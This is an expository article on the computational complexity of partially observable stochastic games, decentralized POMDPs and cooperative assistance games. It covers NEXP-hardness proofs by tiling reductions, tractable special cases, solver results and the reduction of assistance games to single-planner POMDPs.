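# Computational complexity of cooperative and general-sum partially observable stochastic games, and assistants that serve several people

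## What problems are being compared, and how is their difficulty measured?

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a model of several decision makers who act over time on a shared world and each see only part of it. Robot soccer teams, power grids, auctions and poker can all be modelled this way. Researchers divide these games by their payoffs. When all players receive the same payoff, the task is to compute a joint behaviour that is best for everyone. When payoffs may differ, the best outcome for one player can be bad for another, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

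Computational complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its description. Since the 1980s, researchers have used it to classify decision-making problems, starting with a single decision maker and then adding players and private information. The results matter for artificial intelligence partly because of the assistance game, in which a robot works for a human whose goals it does not initially know. A robot with one user can take that user's payoff as its own, but a robot whose users want different things cannot do this for all of them, so the problem is no longer a shared-payoff game.

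### From one decision maker to many

In the simplest model, the Markov decision process (MDP), one decision maker sees the current state of the world, picks an action and collects a reward. The world then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a small rescue example to show what each further feature adds. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. If the rescuer can see which door it is, the problem is a trivial MDP.

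If the state is hidden, the rescuer must choose a door using a signal that is correct with probability 0.8. She faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision maker sees only noisy signals of the state. Her belief is the probability distribution over what is hidden, given what she has observed. After one "left" signal she puts 0.8 on the left door, and after two independent "left" signals she puts 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. In general, if b is the belief before action a, and observation o follows, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where P gives the probabilities of moving between states and Z the probabilities of each observation. A single decision maker can discard her history and keep only the belief, because the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future.

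Now a second rescuer joins, with her own signal and no way to talk to the first. The pair scores 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A problem like this, in which several agents share one payoff but have separate observations, is called a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. A planner who heard both signals would average 6.0 points. If the penalty for splitting up is −2, the rescuers do nearly as well by each following her own signal, averaging 5.36. If it is −20, that policy averages −0.4, and their best policy is to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, which averages zero. The signals are equally good in both versions, but the second has a larger penalty for wrongly guessing what the other rescuer heard. A belief about the victim alone does not account for what the other rescuer heard.

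Finally, let the payoffs come apart: one rescuer, say, earns a bonus for finding the victim herself. Game theorists call payoffs general-sum when they may differ and need not cancel out, and the model is then a POSG. One formal object covers all four models:

G = ⟨n, S, b₀, (Aᵢ), P, (Oᵢ), Z, (Rᵢ), T⟩

A partially observable stochastic game has n players, a finite set S of states, and a distribution b₀ over starting states. Player i has a set of actions Aᵢ, a set of possible observations Oᵢ, and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), where s is the current state and a lists the actions of all players. At each step, all players act at once and each collects a reward. The state then changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the players receive observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) with probability Z(o | s′, a). Player i sees only oᵢ. The game lasts T steps, and T is called the horizon.

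| Model | Players | What each player sees | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the state | one |
| POMDP | one | noisy signals | one |
| Dec-POMDP | two or more | own signals only | the same for all |
| POSG | two or more | own signals only | may differ |
| Assistance game | a human and a robot | both see the world and each other's actions; only the human sees θ | the same for both |

The assistance game in the last row comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), where the game goes by that name. The human has a type θ, a private and fixed preference parameter, and the robot starts with only a prior over θ. Both players see the world state s and each other's actions, and both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the robot's. The game is a Dec-POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ), with θ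 included in the human's observations but not in the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If m is the mean of the robot's belief about θ, then 90 paperclips have an expected value of 90m to her, while the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever her tastes. So the robot should make only paperclips only when m exceeds 5/9 (derived from their numbers). Because the two share a payoff, the human has an incentive to choose her two items to teach the robot her preferences. The only private information in this game is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the two-player problem to a POMDP with one planner, which is far easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP.

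### What counts as a solution

A policy for player i maps the sequence of observations so far to an action or a probability distribution over actions. A joint policy π has one policy per player, and Vᵢ(π) denotes player i's expected total reward under π. Policies are large even in tiny games. With two actions and two possible observations, a player faces 2ᵀ − 1 observation histories over T steps, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵀ − 1 deterministic policies. That makes 128 policies for three steps, about two billion for five, and a number with 308 digits for ten (derived by counting). Garrido-Merchán, who also lets the policy depend on the player's own past actions, gets a number with more than 105,000 digits for ten steps.

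A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone, meaning that Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where π₋ᵢ denotes the other players' policies. In an ε-equilibrium, no player gains more than ε by deviating alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device sends each player a private recommendation, and no player gains by deviating from hers after seeing it. The usual example is a traffic light, where a driver who sees green infers that the cross street has red and so prefers to go. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow their recommendations before seeing them. This is a weaker condition, so it admits more equilibria.

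With these definitions, "solving" a game can mean three quite different jobs, and much confusion about complexity results comes from running them together.

- Best joint plan: find the joint policy with the highest total payoff, on the assumption that everyone will carry it out.
- Some equilibrium: find any one joint policy from which nobody wants to deviate.
- Good equilibrium: find an equilibrium whose welfare reaches a given level, or establish that none exists. Welfare is the sum of the humans' payoffs, so a robot that receives a human's reward does not count twice.

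Garrido-Merchán gives a two-player game that shows the difference between finding the best joint plan and finding some equilibrium. Each player picks 0 or 1. If both pick 1, both receive K; if both pick 0, both receive nothing; if they differ, both lose P. The best joint plan is for both to pick 1. Both picking 0 is also a Nash equilibrium, however large K is, because a player who switches alone loses P. An algorithm that only has to find some equilibrium could therefore correctly return the one where both players receive nothing.

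When all players share the same payoff, the best joint plan is also the best equilibrium. If a player could gain by deviating alone from that plan, everyone would gain, so the plan would not have been the best. This can fail when payoffs conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. The best joint plan is for both to cooperate, which gives a total welfare of 6. But each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, with a welfare of 2.

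Even with a common payoff, computing the best joint plan does not guarantee that people will carry it out. If two agents score only when they send the same symbol, "always 0" and "always 1" are both perfect joint plans, but the agents score nothing if each learned a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise caution that their optimal pair of policies shows what the human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ.

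### Measuring difficulty

A statement such as "Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete" depends on several conventions, the first of which is how the game is encoded. The standard results represent the game as tables with one entry for every combination of states, actions and observations, and measure running time against the total length of those tables. Goldsmith and Mundhenk state this convention in *Competition adds complexity* and warn that more compact descriptions may increase the complexity. The tables grow quickly with the number of players. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the tables can still be impractical for many players. Most of the theorems fix the number of players for this reason.

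The second convention is to replace "find the best policy" with a yes/no question: given a threshold K, does some policy achieve expected reward of at least K? Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues phrase the MDP, the POMDP and the Dec-POMDP this way, which makes the three comparable. They also require the horizon T to be smaller than the number of states, an assumption they describe as unusual. This restriction strengthens their hardness results, which hold even for short games, but their upper bounds depend on it. A shorter version of the paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), adds the requirement that every table entry fit in a constant number of bits.

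Complexity theorists then sort yes/no questions into classes by the resources that suffice to answer them:

- P: polynomial time.
- NP: a yes-answer has a short justification that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.
- EXP: exponential time.
- NEXP: a yes-answer has a justification, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.
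- NEXP^NP: like NEXP, except that the checking procedure may also put questions to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question at once.

NEXP fits the team problem closely because the justification for "yes, this team can reach K" is a full joint policy, which is exponentially long. NEXP^NP fits contests between teams. Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the opposing team does. One can guess the first team's policies and then use the NP oracle to check them against every possible reply.

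Each class in the list contains the one before it, but very few of the containments are known to be strict. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore also from NEXP. They believe, but have not proved, that P differs from NP and from PSPACE, that EXP differs from NEXP, and that NEXP^NP is larger than NEXP.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for them all. (For P itself, the translation must meet a stricter limit, on memory.) A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. A PSPACE-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if P and PSPACE differ, which has not been proved. A NEXP-hard problem has no such algorithm, because P and NEXP are known to differ.

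These results concern the worst case. A hardness theorem shows that any algorithm will be slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not resemble the problems a designer would meet. Such a theorem also doesn't establish how hard any particular game of fixed size is to solve. The theorems assume that the planner is given the tables that define the game. Someone who must learn the game from experience also has to consider how much data that takes. Garrido-Merchán calls confusing the amount of data needed with the amount of computation needed the most common error in the area.

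Equilibrium problems need a different kind of complexity class. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. A POSG with finite tables and a finite horizon is a finite game, since each player has finitely many deterministic policies, so the answer to "Is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. The difficulty lies in finding one, and the relevant class is PPAD, a class of search problems. Its model problem uses a network of one-way links in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. The network is too large to write down, but a short program lists the neighbours of any node. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where some path begins or ends. One must exist because the path cannot go on forever, but following it may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a faster method that works in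 general.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table is PPAD-complete. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because P = NP would make every PPAD problem easy, but PPAD problems being easy is not known to imply P = NP. Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, because the conditions that define one are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions. A good equilibrium may not exist, so searching for one falls outside PPAD.

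### The single-agent results and the horizon they assume

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, settled the two cases with one decision maker. For MDPs the threshold question is P-complete. It is solvable in polynomial time because one can work backwards from the end. Let vₙ(s) be the best expected reward from state s with n steps left, and v₀(s) = 0. Then

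vₙ(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) vₙ₋₁(s′) }

and T passes over the table of states give the answer. Completeness for P adds that highly parallel computers most likely cannot speed this up dramatically.

For POMDPs the question is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because the decision maker's possible actions and the observations that follow them form a tree that is exponentially large but only T levels deep. A computer can explore the tree one path at a time, averaging over observations and taking the maximum over actions, while storing only the current path and some running totals. If the decision maker is restricted to policies without memory, which react only to the latest observation, the problem is NP-complete. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) survey many such cases and find that the complexity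 depends on what the controller observes, how compactly the system is described and which policies are allowed.

Both results assume a short horizon. A horizon of a million takes only 20 bits to write in binary, so a small input can describe a game that lasts exponentially many steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that with the horizon in binary even the MDP, where nothing is hidden, is EXP-complete, which had been an open question since the 1987 paper. Keeping only the latest row of the vₙ table may still take exponential memory, because the numbers in the row can grow to exponentially many digits. The gap that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found between MDPs and POMDPs therefore applies to problems whose horizon is comparable to the size of their description.

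Madani and colleagues (2003) showed in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can always decide whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy that meets a given value threshold. This holds even when a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. With discounting, however, the best value can be approximated as closely as one likes by solving a long enough finite problem, because if no reward exceeds R in size, the rewards after step n add up to at most γⁿR/(1 − γ) (a derivation). According to Garrido-Merchán's account of the same work, even approximation is undecidable without discounting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game with a discount factor and no fixed end, so the finite-horizon classes apply to it only if it is cut off at T steps.

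## How hard is planning for a team that shares one goal?

Adding a second player who shares the payoff but sees different signals makes planning provably intractable. Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given expected reward K, within a horizon T smaller than the number of states, is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of players greater than one. They proved the same for the Dec-MDP, the special case in which the players' combined observations always reveal the state. Planning is still hard in this case because no single player knows the state.

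No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, because P and NEXP are known to differ. For POMDPs, the absence of such an algorithm is only conjectured. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most theorists believe, some team problems take more than exponential time. Earlier work had shown only that Dec-MDPs are NP-hard, which follows from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1982 proof that a simple decision problem with two decision makers is NP-complete.

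### Guessing a joint policy and checking it

Membership in NEXP is the easy half of the theorem. Since T is smaller than the number of states, each player has at most exponentially many observation histories, so one can write out a joint policy in exponential time. To evaluate the policy, one goes through every sequence of joint observations, computes the probability of each state after it, and adds up the rewards weighted by their probabilities. There are exponentially many sequences, so this check also takes exponential time, as membership in NEXP requires.

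A real computer cannot guess the right pair of policies, and the number of candidate pairs grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, each player has 128 policies for three steps, which makes 16,384 pairs. For five steps there are 2⁶² pairs, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about 146 years (derived by counting).

By contrast, a single planner who sees both players' signals and chooses both actions has 69,905 possible histories of joint actions and observations to consider over five steps. With four joint actions to compare at each, working backwards from the end takes fewer than 300,000 comparisons (also derived by counting). She can pick the best joint action at each history separately because she always knows which history has occurred. Two players who cannot talk cannot do this. Player 1's action after seeing "left,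 left" has to serve for everything player 2 might have seen, and changing that action can change player 2's best choice at every one of her own histories.

The proof that the problem is hard uses a puzzle about tiles. Counting policies is not enough, because an algorithm might not need to examine most of them.

### A tiling puzzle disguised as a game

The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a square board with 2ᵏ cells on each side, following rules about which types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. The description is short even when the board is large, and at k = 10 the board already has more than a million cells. The puzzle is NEXP-complete.

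A solution to the tiling puzzle assigns a tile to every cell, and so does a policy for a player who is shown a cell and must name a tile. Bernstein and colleagues used this to build a small game in which a team does well only if both players answer from the same correct tiling. Goldsmith and Mundhenk later simplified the construction in a paper whose main result is that planning for competing teams is even harder.

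In the simplified game, chance selects one of three checks, and each player then sees the position of a cell, one binary digit at a time.

- Same-cell check: both players see the same cell, and they pass if they name the same tile.
- Horizontal check: player 2 sees the cell to the right of player 1's, and they pass if the two tiles may sit side by side.
- Vertical check: the players see neighbouring cells in the same column, and they pass if the two tiles may sit one above the other.

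Naming a tile is the only action that matters. The team earns 1 for passing a check and loses 2²ᵏ⁺² for failing it. Each player sees only her own position and generally cannot tell which check is under way.

The translation must take polynomial time, so the game has to be small and its state cannot store the positions. Goldsmith and Mundhenk avoid storing them by using a property of binary numbers. Adding one to a binary number turns its last 0 into a 1 and all the 1s after it into 0s, as when 0111 becomes 1000, and leaves any earlier digits unchanged. The game can therefore deal out two neighbouring positions digit by digit while keeping track only of how many digits it has dealt and where the two numbers first differ.

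A two-by-two board (k = 1) has cells A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. The game has eight equally likely paths. Four are same-cell checks, two are horizontal checks (A with B, C with D) and two are vertical checks (A with C, B with D). The penalty for failing a check is 16. If the tiles are black and white and neighbours must differ in colour, two players who answer from the same checkerboard pass every check and average 1. If player 1 answers from the checkerboard that starts with white and player 2 from the one that starts with black, each has a correct tiling, but they fail all eight checks and average −16.

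If the rules instead require tiles side by side to differ and each vertical pair to have white above black, no tiling exists, because A and B would both have to be white and also differ. Every pair of policies therefore fails at least one check. The best a team can do is fail exactly one, for an average reward of (7 × 1 − 16)/8 = −1.125 (derived from the construction). So the team can achieve a positive expected reward under the first set of rules but not under the second.

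The same reasoning works on larger boards. The number of equally likely paths is 3 · 4ᵏ − 2ᵏ⁺¹, which is less than the penalty of 4 · 4ᵏ, so a single failed path outweighs all the others. A positive expected reward is therefore possible exactly when a tiling exists. Each player makes only 2k + 3 observations, and the game's tables grow polynomially with the puzzle's description, so a fast algorithm for team planning would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NEXP.

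The simplified game is not a Dec-MDP, because the players' combined observations do not always reveal which check is running. Bernstein and colleagues needed a more elaborate game to cover Dec-MDPs. Their game deals each player a random position, then keeps only one randomly chosen digit of each. After the players have named their tiles, they must repeat their positions digit by digit, and the game computes from these digits whether the cells were equal or adjacent. Misreporting the stored digit lowers the reward by 1, and since a player does not know which of her digits was stored, any policy that ever misreports has a negative expected reward.

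To make the state jointly observable, each player sees the remembered digit of her partner's position. If it differs from her own digit at the same place, she knows that they have different cells, and she could safely name a tile that she would not name in a same-cell check. Bernstein and colleagues therefore consider only histories in which the two digits agree. In these histories, the players' answers must all come from a single tiling. Neighbouring cells always share at least one digit, so these histories are enough to test every pair of neighbours. The game lasts 4 log₂ n + 4 steps for a board of n by n cells, or 44 steps for a board of a million cells, so the hardness does not depend on long games.

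### Why a belief about the world is not enough

The tiling game shows why a team member, unlike a single decision maker, cannot replace her history with a belief about the state. When the players name their tiles, the simplified game is in one of three states, one for each check. Player 1 considers the three checks equally likely whenever she is shown a cell that has neighbours on both of the relevant sides. Her belief about the state is therefore the same for nearly every cell on a large board, but the right tile differs from cell to cell, so histories that produce the same belief can require different actions (a derivation).

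The difference lies in what the partner has seen. Player 1's digits are her only evidence about player 2's digits, and these determine player 2's answer. To choose well, player 1 needs a probability distribution over pairs made up of a state and a history of player 2, and the number of such histories grows exponentially with the horizon. She also needs to know how player 2 responds to each history. In a POMDP the environment responds according to fixed tables, whereas here part of the environment is a policy that the planner is still choosing, and the best choice for player 2 depends in the same way on player 1's policy. There is no single belief that both players hold and know that they share. (An imaginary coordinator can restore one by handing out whole rules of behaviour instead of actions, but the number of possible rules is itself exponential.)

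Planning is hard even when the agents can agree on a plan in advance. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* (2003), Goldman and Zilberstein point out that cooperating agents can often share everything they know while planning, and lose that ability only when they start to act. In the tiling game, the two players may meet beforehand for as long as they like to settle on a tiling, but finding one is hard.

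### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed that some of the complexity bounds on coordination still hold when a policy only has to be close to the best. They modelled a team as a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which several provers try to convince a verifier of a claim. The verifier questions the provers separately so that they cannot adjust their answers to one another. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had proved in 1991 that every problem in NEXP has such a protocol with two provers, and Bernstein and colleagues also link their own theorem to that work.

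Later authors state the consequence more directly. Goldman and Zilberstein describe it as a proof that approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP "remains NEXP". *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) cites it for the claim that finding an ε-optimal joint policy, one whose value is within ε of the best, is NEXP-hard.

How discouraging this is depends on how ε compares with the size of the rewards. In the simplified tiling game, the best expected reward is exactly 1 if a tiling exists and below 0 if none does. Estimating it to within ½ would reveal whether a tiling exists, so it is NEXP-hard (a derivation). But the penalty in this game grows with the board, reaching about 4.2 million for a board of a million cells. Rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 can shrink the gap between solvable and unsolvable puzzles to less than a millionth.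 This argument therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm whose error is always within, say, one percent of the largest possible loss.

### Structure that makes planning easier

In the worst case, players can affect each other's states and signals and can remember everything, but they have no free communication. Researchers have changed these assumptions one at a time to see which matter. In the table, a feature "separates" if each player's part of it depends only on her own state and action, or on outside conditions that no player can affect.

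| Restriction on the team problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| none | NEXP-complete |
| observations jointly reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| the same, and rewards separate | NEXP-complete |
| the same, and transitions and observations separate, but the reward is joint | NP-complete |
| the same, and transitions, observations and rewards all separate | P-complete |
| players react only to their latest observation | NP-complete |
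| players share all observations at once, for free | PSPACE-complete (derived) |
| the same, and observations jointly reveal the state | P-complete (derived) |

Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate independent transitions and observations with two robots that try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. A robot's move succeeds with some probability, and otherwise it stays put. Each robot sees only its own coordinates. A robot's past movements give no evidence about the other's, so it loses nothing by remembering only its current location and the time. On a ten-by-ten grid over 20 steps, its policy is a table of 2,000 moves, which is short enough to guess and check in polynomial time. The problem is still NP-hard, because the joint reward makes each robot's best table depend on the other's. If a rope joins the robots, so that one can pull the other along, their transitions are no longer independent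 and the argument fails.

Goldman and Zilberstein give polynomial-time algorithms for some of these problems in which the agents try to reach a goal. For example, if robots have only one place to meet and every move carries the same penalty, each robot can take the route there with the fewest moves.

Limiting memory also brings the problem down to NP. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that it is NP-complete for two or more players when each player reacts only to her latest observation. A policy is then a list with one action per observation, which is no longer than the game's tables. A single decision maker without memory faces a problem in the same class, so adding teammates does not raise the complexity class. Limiting memory may greatly reduce the reward, though. In the tiling game, a player without memory has forgotten her position by the time she must answer, so she names the same tile for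 every cell. On the two-by-two checkerboard, the best pair of such players fails four of the eight checks and averages −7.5, while players who remember their positions average 1 (a derivation).

Communication helps most when it is free and instant. If players can exchange all their observations at every step, they hold the same belief, and the team becomes a single decision maker that chooses joint actions. The problem is then a POMDP, or an MDP if the observations jointly reveal the state (a derivation). In the tiling game, two players who could compare positions would know which check was being run and could pass it by picking any two tiles that fit. They would average 1 even under the rules that admit no tiling, where players who cannot communicate average −1.125 at best.

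Goldman and Zilberstein, however, assume that a message has a cost, for instance in bandwidth or in the risk that competitors overhear it. They prove that exchanging observations is enough for optimal control, so the players need no richer language. They also find that allowing communication does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they consider. One reason is that the cost can be so high that the best policy is never to communicate, and the planning problem is then the same as the original one (a derivation).

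In *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (2009), Allen and Zilberstein found that small departures from independence are enough to undo these reductions in complexity. Even if the team's reward separates, for example into the sum of what each player earns alone, the problem remains NEXP-complete when one player's actions still affect another's state or signals. In this respect, joint dynamics are a greater obstacle than a joint reward.

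Allen and Zilberstein proved that planning is also NEXP-complete in two models that researchers had designed to keep interaction small. In both, each player sees her own state perfectly and earns her own rewards. In the event-driven model, the players' worlds are separate except that certain events in one player's history change what happens to the other. For example, one player may be unable to finish a task until the other has completed a preliminary step. In the second model, players affect each other only by changing which actions are available. For example, two people may ignore each other completely but share a single rowboat, so that if one takes it across the stream, the other can no longer use it. The complexity of the event-driven model drops to NP if the number of dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so that doubling the states adds at most a fixed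 number of dependencies.

Allen and Zilberstein conclude from these results that many common problems will require approximate or heuristic methods. They also stress that the results describe the worst case and that specialised algorithms had already solved interesting instances of both models in reasonable time. The difficulty of a typical instance remained an open question, partly because nobody has a good definition of a typical planning problem.

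### What current solvers can do

The leading exact methods search through partial policies, which fix the players' actions for some histories and leave the rest undecided. For each partial policy, the solver computes an optimistic estimate of the reward still within reach, and it always extends the one with the highest estimate. The search ends when a complete policy has the highest estimate, because no other policy can beat it. Older versions decided all the actions for a time step at once, which gave each node in the search tree a doubly exponential number of branches. Koops (2025), a master's thesis, describes a tree that fixes one action for one history at a time, which keeps the number of branches at each node constant but makes the tree much deeper.

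Exact search still runs out of time or memory at short horizons. The exact solver that Koops and others published in 2023 reaches a horizon of only 10 on BoxPushing, a standard test problem in which two robots must cooperate to move a large box, and 6 on Grid, a version of the meeting problem.

Koops and colleagues gave up the guarantee of optimality to reach longer horizons. Their policy search lets each player remember only her last few observations, at most three in the reported runs, and discards the least promising partial policies so that the search must finish. A second algorithm computes an upper bound on the value of any policy by assuming that the players learn the true state from time to time. Extra information can only help a team, so the value of this easier problem is at least as high as that of the real one. The best possible value lies between the value of the policy found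 and the upper bound. The table gives the tightest upper bound known at the time for each problem. For Mars, this is 265.7, from the optimistic estimates of the 2023 exact solver, while the new algorithm gives 273.4.

| Test problem | Horizon | Their policy | Best earlier policy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxPushing | 100 | 2433.5 | 2420.3 | 2453.4 |
| DecTiger | 100 | 170.9 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
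| Mars | 100 | 234.1 | 249.9 | 265.7 |
| Grid | 50 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 47.2 |

On BoxPushing the policy is within one percent of the upper bound, so it is certainly close to optimal, and the fastest settings found a policy almost as good in 9 seconds. The gap between policy and bound is much wider on the other problems. On DecTiger, where two agents listen at two doors for a tiger, the policy reaches only 83 percent of the bound, and it is unclear from these results how much of the gap is due to a weak policy and how much to a loose bound. Grid is difficult for this method because good long-run policies require moves that look bad in the short run. The table's policy for Grid comes from the faster settings because the high-quality settings ran out of memory.

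These results are consistent with the NEXP theorem. In the test problems, old observations usually matter little, so a player who remembers only the last three can do nearly as well as one who remembers them all. In the tiling game, a player needs every digit of her position, and with such a short memory she would forget most of them before she had to name a tile.

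## Why is helping one person easier than the general team problem?

In the tiling game, planning is hard because each player's private knowledge grows as the game goes on. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the only private knowledge is the human's type θ, which never changes. This lowers the problem to the complexity class of planning for a single decision maker who sees noisy signals.

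### A planner who sees only what everyone sees

The method behind this result comes from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which introduces it with a one-step example. Two players see a common signal, and each also sees a private signal before picking an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. A strategy gives an action for each of the four signal combinations a player might see, so each player has 16 strategies and the team has 256 pairs to compare.

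Suppose a coordinator sees the common signal but neither private one. She gives each player a prescription, a rule that maps the player's private signal to an action. Each player has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can choose the best pair for each value of the common signal separately, so she compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256. She still finds the best pair of strategies, because every pair of strategies consists of one pair of prescriptions for each value of the common signal.

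The players don't need a real coordinator. The coordinator's prescriptions depend only on what every player has seen, so players who have agreed on the plan can each work them out.

In a game with many steps, the method goes as follows:

1. Divide what the players know at each step into common information, which all of them have, and each player's private information. The common information never shrinks.
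2. Let the coordinator see the common information and choose a prescription for each player.
3. Treat the coordinator as the single decision maker in a POMDP. Her hidden state consists of the world state and everyone's private information, her actions are the prescriptions, and her observations are whatever becomes common at each step.
4. Compute her belief over that hidden state, and find the best prescriptions for each belief by working backwards from the last step.
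5. Have each player compute the same belief, look up her own prescription and apply it to her private information.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent because every joint strategy has a matching coordinator strategy with the same expected result, and vice versa. They also explain why improving one player at a time cannot establish this. If player 1's strategy depends on some detail of the common history, player 2 may have to remember that detail to predict her, even if it does not affect the coordinator's belief. The coordinator avoids this problem by choosing everyone's behaviour together.

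How much the method helps depends on how much stays private. Suppose two players, each with two actions and two possible observations, share everything after a delay. With a one-step delay, only the current observation is private and each player has four possible prescriptions. That number rises to 16 with a two-step delay, 256 with three steps and 65,536 with four. If they never share anything, the number of possible prescriptions for each player at step ten has 309 digits (derived by counting). Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, list this growth among the basic difficulties of the field.

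### One secret that never changes

In the assistance game, the whole history of states and actions is common information, and the only private information is the human's type θ. The coordinator therefore gives the human a rule δ that assigns an action to each type, and gives the robot a single action. Her hidden state is (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that every assistance game with state set S and type set Θ reduces to a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include each player's observation history.

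Because everyone sees the state s, the coordinator is uncertain only about θ and has the same belief about it as the robot. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The human can compute this belief too, since she has seen everything the robot has seen.

The paperclips and staples example shows what a prescription looks like. If the human ignored the robot when choosing her two items, she would make two of whichever kind she prefers, and one of each only if θ were exactly ½. In the optimal plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

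The cut-offs come from comparing totals. Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each from her and 50 of each from the robot are worth 51, so the two are equal at θ = 41/92. At θ = 0.49, she loses 0.02 on her own items by choosing one of each and gains 4.1 on the robot's. If all values of θ are equally likely, the optimal plan averages about 69.3, compared with 69 for the plan in which she ignores the robot (a derivation). The gain is small because teaching raises the total only for people with nearly balanced tastes.

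After each move, the coordinator removes from her belief every type whose prescribed action differs from the one the human took. The relative weights of the remaining types stay the same because the world's transitions do not depend on θ. Her belief is therefore always the initial one restricted to some subset of the types. With ten types there are 1,024 subsets, so only finitely many beliefs can arise (a derivation).

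If the number of types is fixed, say at ten, the planner can therefore tabulate every combination of state and surviving types and solve the game in time polynomial in the rest of the description. If the game has a discount factor below 1 and no fixed end, the same table turns it into an MDP with finitely many states, which an algorithm can solve exactly. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can always decide the corresponding question.

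### Why polynomial memory is enough

When the number of types can grow, the number of prescriptions becomes the main computational difficulty. The coordinator has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible prescriptions for the human and can combine each with any of the |Aᴿ| robot actions. With 3 human actions, there are 59,049 prescriptions per robot action for 10 types and about 3.5 billion for 20 types.

For this reason, one cannot simply cite the theorem that POMDPs are in PSPACE. That theorem measures memory against the length of the POMDP's tables, and the coordinator's tables have a column for every prescription, so they are exponentially longer than the description of the assistance game. But a direct argument works (a derivation). Take the short-horizon question: can the pair reach an expected total reward of K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states? Let w(θ) be the probability that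 the human's type is θ and that the game has followed the path so far. This is a belief that nobody has rescaled to add up to 1. The best reward still available at step t is

Vₜ(s, w) = max over δ and aᴿ of { Σ_θ w(θ) R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + Σ over aᴴ and s′ of Vₜ₊₁(s′, w′) }

where w′(θ) = w(θ) · P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and w′(θ) = 0 otherwise. After the last step V is zero.

A computer can evaluate this formula by exploring the tree of public histories one path at a time. At each step, it stores the state, one prescription, one robot action, one vector w and a few running totals. A prescription for ten types is a list of ten actions, and although there are 59,049 such lists, the computer can try them in order and overwrite each with the next. The numbers in w are products of at most T + 1 table entries, so each needs only polynomially many bits. The path has at most T steps, so the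 total memory is polynomial, although the running time may be exponential.

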